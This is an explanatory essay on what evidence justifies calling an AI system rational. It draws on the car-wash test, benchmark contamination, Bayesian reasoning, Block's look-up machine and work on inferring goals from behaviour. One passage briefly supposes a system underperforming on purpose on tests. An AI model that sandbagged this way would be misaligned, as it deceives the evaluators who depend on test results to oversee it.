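# What evidence justifies calling an AI system rational?

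## What it means to call an AI system rational

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs, choices and reasoning. People meet it when they believe what their evidence supports and act sensibly given what they believe and want. AI systems now produce answers, plans and mathematical proofs that would count as rational coming from a person. But a system can produce a good answer without having good reasons for it, so good output does not settle whether the system itself is rational. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, opens with the point that how far people can trust a system, and how closely they must supervise it, depends on whether it reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning.

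Early in 2026, a question circulated online about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 11 of them answered "drive". Wunderlich was writing for Opper, a company that sells access to such models, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the test is better as an illustration than as a measure of current AI. It is useful because the 11 models reached the right answer in very different ways.

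Some correct answers were lucky, meaning that the system could easily have failed given how it reached them. Wunderlich asked every model the same question ten more times, and only five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time. Kimi K2.5, which had been right at first, was right in five of the ten repeats.

Memorisation, which means reproducing a stored answer or one nearly identical to it, would produce much steadier answers. The question was already circulating when Wunderlich ran the test, and any later model trained on text that includes the discussion could answer "drive" ten times out of ten from memory.

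Shallow pattern-matching means using features that accompany right answers in familiar cases but do not make them right. Most of the wrong answers to the car-wash question cited the short distance. That cue works well for a trip to the bakery, so a model that relies on it will look sensible until it meets an errand where a short distance doesn't make walking the right choice. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives another example of what sceptics have in mind, a model that infers that a knocked-over glass may break simply because "glass" and "break" occur together in text. The paper also notes that people who can state the rule for even numbers still often mistake 798 for odd. Of 10,000 people who answered the car-wash question for Wunderlich, only 71.5% chose to drive. So unless people never reason, an occasional lapse into pattern-matching can't be enough to show that a system never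 does.

Success can also come from outside help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. When it was told to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, it answered correctly 85% of the time. The instruction did not contain the answer, so the model still did some of the reasoning, but a person had supplied the missing step of stating the goal first. Web search also makes it harder to tell how much credit the model deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access and other software. A system may find an answer that its model could not have worked out.

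### Output and process

Calling an AI system "rational" can mean two different things. A system has output rationality if its answers or choices are the ones a rational agent would give, whatever produced them. It has process rationality if it produces them by responding to the reasons that support them. A test of Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, illustrates the difference. Sonar was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. On the first run it answered "drive", explaining that walking burns calories and food production uses energy, so walking that distance pollutes more than driving. On all ten reruns it gave the same explanation but concluded "walk". The first answer was right because the car has to be at the car wash, which the explanation never mentioned.

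Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Are Language Models Rational?*. On what they call the deflationary notion, an AI is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. On the representational notion, its behaviour must also arise in the proper way from inner states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. They also distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of norms of rationality that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it.

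Philosophers disagree about how much process rationality demands. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a demanding tradition, represented by Paul Boghossian, on which reasoners must take their premises to justify their conclusion. Critics object that this rules out unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do. They require only that the system move from one inner state to the next by general procedures sensitive to the structure of a problem, rather than by stored pairings of inputs and outputs. Experiments can provide some evidence of whether a system meets this more modest standard, but it is much harder to see what experiment would settle whether it meets the demanding one.

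Whether a belief is rational depends on the evidence, while whether an action is rational also depends on the agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives belief in astrology as an example of an irrational belief and gambling one's life savings on a horse race as an example of an irrational action. It also discusses Lois, who eats fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. The contamination is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational, because she had no access to that fact. A bad result is therefore weak evidence of irrationality until one knows what information the agent had.

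Language models can act wrongly even when they have the relevant information. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each with numbers that encourage calculation. The best of 12 models refused on the right grounds in 54.8% of cases. Another, GLM-5.1, went along with the request in 86.2% of the cases where its own text had identified the problem. When the researchers removed the task from such cases and asked only about the underlying fact, the models could often state it. Cognitive scientists would call this a gap between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion under particular limits. The scores do not measure how often models fail in daily use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong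 model had answered wrongly.

Coherence is the agreement of a system's beliefs or choices with one another, whether or not they are true or good. Philosophers call this structural rationality and distinguish it from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, illustrates substantive rationality with believing what one's evidence supports and making sensible decisions. The encyclopedia's example of incoherence is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is wrong but agree that the pair is incoherent. An examiner can therefore run formal tests of coherence without knowing which answers are right. But a coherent system may be wrong throughout. Of Wunderlich's 53 models, 33 gave the same wrong answer, "walk",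 on all ten reruns. Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rational" for coherence alone, but epistemologists mostly count a failure to follow the evidence as irrational too.

The zoologist Alex Kacelnik sorted these usages by discipline in "Meanings of Rationality" (2006). Psychologists and philosophers call a belief or action rational if it comes from reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, meaning that they maximise some single quantity, whatever that quantity is and however the agent arrives at the choices. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes.

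An animal can be rational by one standard and not by another. A reed warbler that always feeds the widest open beak in its nest meets the economist's standard, because it chooses consistently. But if a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler raises the cuckoo while its own brood dies. Its behaviour also doesn't show whether it reasons at all. An animal whose preferences among three foods run in a circle violates the economist's standard, yet it may still thrive if all three are nourishing. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two co-authors with the general result that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

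Machines have no genes to pass on, so the nearest equivalent to the biologist's standard is whether a machine does the job its makers built it for. A chess endgame table stores the outcome of every position with a handful of pieces. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays those positions perfectly and consistently, so it meets both this standard and the economist's without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as "Blockhead", that holds conversations in the same way, by looking up stored replies.

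### Language models, benchmarks and contamination

Most of the evidence in dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is given the tokens so far. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To write a passage, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

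Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it on trillions of words of text and code and gradually adjust its weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good responses and on rewards. The rewards come from people ranking its answers or, for mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

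Some researchers think this description already settles the matter. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a model as a map from text to probabilities for the next token, and argues that its reasoning-like outputs reflect statistical regularities and not explicit logical mechanisms. Millière and Buckner describe a similar inference as the redescription fallacy. People conclude that because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, prediction is all the model does, and it therefore cannot reason. This mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. Their reply seems right, because a network that worked through a proof internally before emitting each token would also be a map from text to probabilities, so the mapping alone cannot show which kind of computation happens inside. The reply still leaves open whether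 models reason, and answering that requires examining their internal computation.

The difference between pretraining and post-training also matters for belief. Hofweber and colleagues consider the argument that a pretrained model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. According to this argument, a belief is defective if it is false, but the model's states are only supposed to fit the training text. They think the argument has force for models that have only been pretrained. But post-training can reward truthful answers, and truth may then become part of what the internal states are for. On this view, a pretrained model may be arational, while the chatbot that developers make from it may count as rational or irrational.

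Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and distorted the clues to fit. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Such steps have brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but the gains alone don't show whether the written steps produce the answer.

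A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it has not seen. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from three developers, when probed for contamination, could all reproduce the original repairs or the exact wording of problem descriptions for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt contained little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI compares this to students seeing an exam beforehand. A low score can also mislead, because OpenAI's audit found flawed tests or descriptions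 in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which one of its models had often failed.

### Weighing one explanation against another

Evidence supports the claim that a system is rational, over a rival explanation, only so far as the evidence would be more probable if the system were rational than if the rival were true. The likelihood ratio measures this: the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect on opinion. Write R for reasoning, M for memorisation and E for the evidence:

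P(R | E) / P(M | E) = [P(R) / P(M)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | M)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a system answers 20 four-option questions and gets all of them right. A guesser has a one in four chance on each question, so the probability of a perfect score is 0.25^20, or about 9 in 10 trillion. For a reasoner who is right 90% of the time on each question, independently, the probability is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. For a system that has memorised the answers, it is about 1. A perfect score is therefore more than 130 billion times as likely from reasoning as from guessing, which makes guessing very unlikely, provided nobody picked this run out of a vast number of attempts. But the score is also about 8 times as likely from memorisation as from reasoning. Someone who initially thought reasoning ten times as likely as memorisation should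 now put the odds at about 1.2 to 1 in favour of reasoning.

That factor of 8 depends on assuming that the reasoner gets one question in ten wrong. A reasoner who is right 99% of the time has about a 0.82 probability of a perfect score, so the score hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses. However skilled the reasoner is, a perfect score can't be good evidence against memorisation, because no system can do better on those questions than one that already has the answers.

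If 20 new questions of the same kind and difficulty replace the old ones, the reasoner's chance stays at 0.12, but the memoriser must guess because it has no answers to recall.

| Explanation | All 20 original questions right | All 20 new questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 9 in 10 trillion | 9 in 10 trillion |
| Reasoning, right 90% of the time | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Memorised answers to the original questions | about 1 | 9 in 10 trillion |
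| A surface cue that is right 90% of the time in both sets | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A perfect score on the new set favours reasoning over memorisation by 130 billion to 1, the same ratio that earlier counted against guessing. A score of 18 out of 20 still favours reasoning by about 180 million to 1. A score of 5, the average from guessing, favours memorisation by about 22 billion to 1.

All this assumes that the system has not seen the new questions before, which examiners can check. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to reconstruct parts of test items that do not follow from the question, such as the exact wording of a wrong option. The models succeeded far less often on freshly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. However, failure to find memorisation can be weak evidence that there was none. *KMMMU*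 (2026) gave three models the first 35% of the text of questions from a Korean benchmark, asked for the rest, and found no strong evidence of memorisation. But the models usually did not try to continue the text faithfully, and a model that does not recite a question may still have memorised it.

The harder case is the table's last row, where the right option tends to be the longest one in both sets of questions. A system that picks the longest option then does as well as the reasoner on each set, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and another thousand questions of the same kind would not change that. To tell the two apart, an examiner has to write questions in which the longest option is wrong.

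## Thought experiments about what outputs alone can show

Suppose an examiner kept writing new questions until no system could pass by relying on surface cues, and a system still answered every question sensibly. Many people would call it rational without asking how it produced its answers. Alan Turing proposed a similar test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that sensible answers would not be enough, however good the questions.

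### Block's look-up machine

Block begins by removing the human judge, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, by spotting key words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore argues against a stricter view, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

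He then describes the machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A very large team writes out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, and picks again. The argument runs as follows:

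1. If the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks were enough for intelligence, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The look-up machine has that capacity.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block denies that this reasoning would make every computer's intelligence the property of its programmers, because they could instead give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its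 own. He adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if it had come into being by cosmic accident. It is unintelligent because it does so little processing, and the programmer's intelligence only explains why it looks clever.

Block's argument does not require intelligent beings to work as people do. It rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, and Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds used quite different methods from ours.

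Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. With 50,000 possible words and 1,000 places to fill, there are 50,000^1000 strings, or about 10^4699. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^3000 were a sensible conversation, there would be 10^1699 of them, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block considers a smaller estimate of 10^1500 hour-long conversations, assuming 10^15 meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per hour. He also points out that the programmers could store just one reply to each thing the other party might say. The total would then depend only on the choices for that party's 50 sentences, which reduces it to 10^750.

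Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence simply were the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent. This seems right, but it means that the look-up machine supports only the claim that outputs do not constitute rationality, not the separate claim that they are not evidence of it.

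Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, rely on this difference in defending the view that language models have minds. They describe their argument as "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". If we find a man standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the possibility in principle that he is innocent doesn't weaken our case. In terms of Bayes' rule, sensible replies are as probable given a look-up table as they are given reasoning, but the table's prior probability is close to zero because it cannot exist.

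Smaller look-up tables can exist, however. To pass a test, a machine only needs to store the conversations the examiner is likely to start. The 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and their solutions would fit easily on a phone. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest stock of conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks, and thinks it might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. So the size of the full table is a strong reason to doubt that a machine is using look-up when the examiner could have asked any of an enormous range of questions, but little reason when the questions are few or predictable.

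Even in the favourable case, a network's size rules out only the possibility that it has stored every conversation. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot contain 10^750 conversations. If it replies sensibly across that range, it must be using some more general method. That method could be reasoning, a large collection of surface cues, or a mixture of the two.

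Responding in 1978 to an early version of Block's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested building the point about size into the definition of intelligence. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the required resources exploding as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on inner processing. He also doubts the condition because, if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail it. Human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful.

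### Treating a system as rational

To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do what serves those goals. On Dennett's view, if such predictions work well, the system has beliefs and goals. He also describes a physical stance, which is to predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature.

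In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples and add one from AI. There is no need to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because Newton's laws predict its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The added example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

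The look-up machine would do very well by this standard, because anyone who treated it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies about as well as hers. So unless one adds Dennett's condition about resources, the machine has beliefs and goals according to the intentional stance. Successful prediction of this kind is good evidence of output rationality, but it doesn't show whether a system has process rationality.

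Donald Davidson held that interpreters must presume that a speaker is rational. Their only evidence is what the speaker says and does, and the same words fit many combinations of meaning and belief. Suppose someone says that cats bark and chase sticks. They may have strange beliefs about cats, but more likely they use "cat" to mean dog. We conclude this by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson thought that error makes sense only against a background of success, so a creature that got everything wrong would not have beliefs at all.

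Charity makes it harder to use interpretation as evidence of rationality. If a model tells someone to walk to the car wash, a charitable interpreter could suppose it believes the person only wants to pay a bill there, which would make the advice sensible. But if interpreters may always choose beliefs that make an answer sensible, their finding that the system is rational isn't evidence that it is. They need to infer its beliefs and goals from some of its outputs and then test that interpretation on others. Here they could ask the model why the person is going to the car wash. If it answers "to wash the car", the charitable interpretation fails.

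The same problem arises with utility in economics. A utility function assigns each option a number, and the economist's rational agent maximises that number. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. The animal with circular preferences among three foods takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking of the foods fits its choices. A utility function still fits them all if it gives 1 to "A when the choice is A or B", 1 to "B when the choice is B or C", and so on. The same method would make a falling stone a utility maximiser. Calling a system a utility maximiser is therefore informative only if we restrict what the utility may depend on, for instance to the food the animal ends up eating.

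### Telling goals apart from rationality

Restricting utility in this way requires some view of what the system wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little we can learn about that from behaviour. They wrote about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any system that acts.

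They call what a system would do in every situation its policy, π. They explain the policy by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation and stands for the system's goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the system's rationality and biases. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. Even then, any reward function fits the policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

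Three of the explanations that fit are what they call degenerate. In the first, the system has no preferences, only habits. In the second, it is perfectly rational and its only preference is to do exactly what it does, which is the trivial utility function again. The third reverses both the preference and the planner, so the system's preference is to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest score.

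Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the three degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. More generally, for every planner p and reward function R that fit, the reversed pair (−p, −R) fits equally well, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

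Someone guessing on a 20-question true-or-false test would get every answer wrong about once in a million attempts, so if a system does this, its answers almost certainly depend somehow on which statements are true. The system may want wrong answers and be very good at finding them, or it may want right answers and have a fault that flips each one. Both explanations fit the answers, and neither is noticeably simpler.

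These results assume a programming language in which operations such as "take the negative" are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we still cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

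People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. People who test AI systems make such an assumption whenever they assume that a system told to solve a problem is trying to solve it. That is usually reasonable, but it would mislead them about a system that was underperforming on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies only to evidence from behaviour, not to evidence about a system's inner workings.

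Orseau and colleagues use assumptions of this kind to compare two sorts of description of a system. A "device" description specifies which output follows which input, while an "agent" description includes a goal and the assumption that the system mostly does what best serves it. They start with even odds between the two, calculate how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule.

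Their test case is a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons with some rate of error. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
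|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | more than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | Agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The agent description was the better explanation even for the inefficient route, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there. So the method can identify a goal behind imperfect behaviour and can also show that there is none, which is an advance on saying that everything maximises something.

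The verdicts depend on which descriptions are compared. In another trial, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description easily beat the device description if it allowed for a change of goal, and lost if it did not. The list of goals was also very short and did not include "follow the walls", so a triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues propose a version that covers every goal a computer could represent and gives longer goals a lower prior probability. The goal "do exactly what I did" then gains little, because it is very long when the behaviour is complicated. But they warn that if one also counts computing time against the device descriptions, everything may start to look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning is not counted. To correct for this, they propose an extra penalty on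 goals, though someone has to choose its size.

This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the agent description assumes from the start that an agent mostly takes the best step towards its goal. That assumption, rather than the triangle's behaviour, rules out a triangle that hated the magenta balloon and planned perversely. The comparison also leaves out how the system works inside, so AlphaGo's move-picker qualifies as an agent although it only reacts to the board, and Blockhead presumably would too.

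### Whether language models think

Davidson's link between belief and rationality can also count against a system. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that even if we suppose ChatGPT thinks, it responds wrongly to the evidence it has, and so is not rational. They also hold that thinkers are rational by nature, and conclude that ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The most dated premise is that ChatGPT is not rational, since the paper came out in 2024 and concerns a version older than nearly all of today's reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot. One proof doesn't show that a model responds well to evidence in general, and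 *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) gives Stoljar and Zhang some recent support. It tested models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 and found that "rational value risk" was still widespread. Longer reasoning made the models more rational, with diminishing returns. The models therefore seem to be rational to some degree, while the argument needs them not to be rational at all.

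It is also unclear what ChatGPT's evidence is. If a falsehood is common in its training text and nothing it has encountered contradicts that falsehood, repeating it might be a correct response to the evidence, just as Lois was not irrational to eat fish she couldn't have known was contaminated.

The claim that thinkers are by nature rational can mean several things. If it means that thinkers always respond correctly to their evidence, then people don't think either, since more than a quarter of those who answered Wunderlich's car-wash question wrongly chose to walk. If it means that thinkers mostly respond correctly, or are able to, it is far more plausible. But then the argument's other premise must be that ChatGPT mostly fails or is unable to succeed, and a list of blunders would not establish that.

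In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest that if language models think, they probably do so only by association, with one thought leading to another because the two have gone together before, as "salt" leads to "pepper". Such thinking would be arational rather than irrational. If they are right, a model could think without having any process rationality, and showing that a system thinks would not help to show that it is rational.

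Cappelen and Dever approach the dispute from the opposite side. They say humans are excellent at detecting minds, and point out that we don't believe trees are talking to us. Many people who use language models judge that the models answer questions and believe things. Cappelen and Dever argue that we should accept these judgements unless there is evidence against them. We can then draw further conclusions in the ordinary way, for example by taking a model's correct answers as a sign of knowledge, as we do when we set an exam.

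Our record of detecting minds is a weak guide to AI systems because we built it up on people, animals, trees and pavements, none of which had learned from trillions of words of human writing. Machines that did imitate conversation, such as ELIZA, easily fooled people. Fluent talk was once very strong evidence of a mind because nothing without a mind could produce it. A system trained to continue human text would probably talk fluently whether or not it had a mind, so its fluency is much weaker evidence. Sensible answers to hard and unfamiliar questions are better evidence, because imitation alone is less likely to produce them.

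Cappelen and Dever's reply to the charge of irrationality is more convincing. They discuss an old set of block-stacking puzzles on which an early model produced workable plans 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. They note that later models already did better, and that a success rate depends heavily on who picks the tasks. An eight-year-old is good at planning how to eat a chocolate bar and bad at planning many other things, but nobody concludes that the child can't plan. A critic therefore has to explain why failure on one particular set of tasks matters more than success on another.

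Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine similar arguments in *Deflating Deflationism* but defend a weaker conclusion. They accept that failures can be evidence that an ability is missing. If a pupil does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we should suspect that the pupil memorised that tutor's questions. But a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as individual letters, which is more a limit on their input than a flaw in their reasoning.

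They also point out that the answer depends on how much one builds into the idea of a belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, language models may have no beliefs. If making simple assertions or varying one's behaviour with the context is enough, chess computers have beliefs too. Grzankowski and colleagues settle on a "modest inflationism". They think it reasonable to credit models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense if the models have inner states that represent something and help to cause behaviour in the right way. They are more cautious about consciousness and rational deliberation, which they consider more demanding. So one can consistently accept that a model has beliefs and doubt that it deliberates rationally.

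Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how such impressive models can behave in such apparently irrational ways. They turn to social scientists, who have long had to decide how to understand strange behaviour in other cultures and whether ever to call it irrational. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches from that work, partly because these help to identify when behaviour is irrational and "better explained in non-rational terms". An interpreter who takes these approaches can stop being charitable at some point and doesn't have to reach a single verdict on the whole system. The same interpreter could explain a model's answer to the coffee-bean riddle by the clues it compared, and its miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" by the way software splits up words.

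## When "it is rational" explains a success and when it only names it

Calling a model's answer rational can be correct without explaining the answer. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in his comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In a mock examination, doctors ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He replies that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to bring sleep, and the doctors applaud. "The model solved the problem because it is rational" may explain no more than the student's answer does.

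Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sets out critics' objections to the student's answer. The best-known is that the answer is circular, because if "has a dormitive virtue" only means "reliably brings sleep", the student has just repeated the question. A defender can reply that the virtue is something real in the opium, distinct from the sleep it produces. But then the answer is mysterious, because nobody knows anything about this virtue except that it brings sleep. Other critics object that the answer leaves out causal detail a doctor could use, such as the fact that opium contains alkaloids like morphine, which bind to opiate receptors in the brain. A less common objection is that bringing sleep is too specific to be one of nature's basic powers. Nicolas Malebranche complained in the seventeenth century that philosophers gave fire as many powers as it had effects, such as drying,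 hardening and softening things. People do the same with AI if they credit a model with a "planning ability" only because it passed a planning test, and with a "social reasoning ability" only because it passed a social reasoning test.

"Because it is rational" can be a circular or mysterious explanation, depending on what "rational" means. If it means output rationality, the explanation is circular, because it amounts to claiming that the model gave the answer a rational agent would give because it gives such answers. If it means process rationality, the explanation isn't circular, because a lucky guesser could have given the same answer without that process. But until someone describes the process, we don't know how the model reached its answer.

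The student's answer does have some value. Taylor points out that it directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. It also sounds better in a comparison. If Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, we needn't suppose that Laura was more tired. On Taylor's own view, an explanation has to report something the fact depends on and suit the occasion. The student's answer might therefore be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar but not in a clinic, where people usually want a mechanism they can act on. Similarly, "the model worked it out" can be informative if the alternative is that the model found the answer by web search. An investigator then knows to examine the model, but not what to look for there.

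Scientific names can explain just as little. Psychologists call people's tendency to hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making the "McGurk effect". Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, points out that the McGurk effect doesn't explain why anyone hears that consonant, because hearing it is the McGurk effect. Cummins thinks that abilities, such as seeing depth or learning a language, also need explaining, and that we explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how they fit together. An assembly line, for example, can build a complicated product because each worker can do one simple task and the tasks come in the right order. On this view, rationality is mostly something to explain, and to explain a model's success we should say which simpler abilities produced it.

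The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about "emergence", a word for large-scale behaviour that arises from many small interacting parts. He objects to saying that intelligence is emergent and stopping there, because the claim yields no new predictions and almost everything larger than a quark arises from smaller parts. He accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because physicists have a detailed model of those interactions. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* answers that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon, because it means that the whole has properties its parts lack. This seems right. If a model's ability to plan is emergent, then no single weight can plan, and usually the speaker also means that no programmer wrote a planning routine. But Yudkowsky is also right that little follows from this.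 If we found that the model could plan a holiday but not a factory schedule, calling its planning emergent would not explain why.

### Why a name can feel like an explanation

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether a name makes an explanation more satisfying. They ran three experiments, each with 160 adults in the United States. In one story, Randy takes a valuable painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that Randy did this because he has "Depathapy", which the story described as a tendency to copy other people and do whatever they tell him. Others read the same description without the invented name. Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7.

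In the first experiment, the average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it. In the second, both versions described a "condition that is defined by" the tendency, and the name still helped, with averages of 4.39 and 3.58. In the third, both versions said the condition "causes" the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists, so the name adds little once the explanation mentions a cause. Consistent with this, participants who saw the name in the first two experiments were more inclined to agree that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause.

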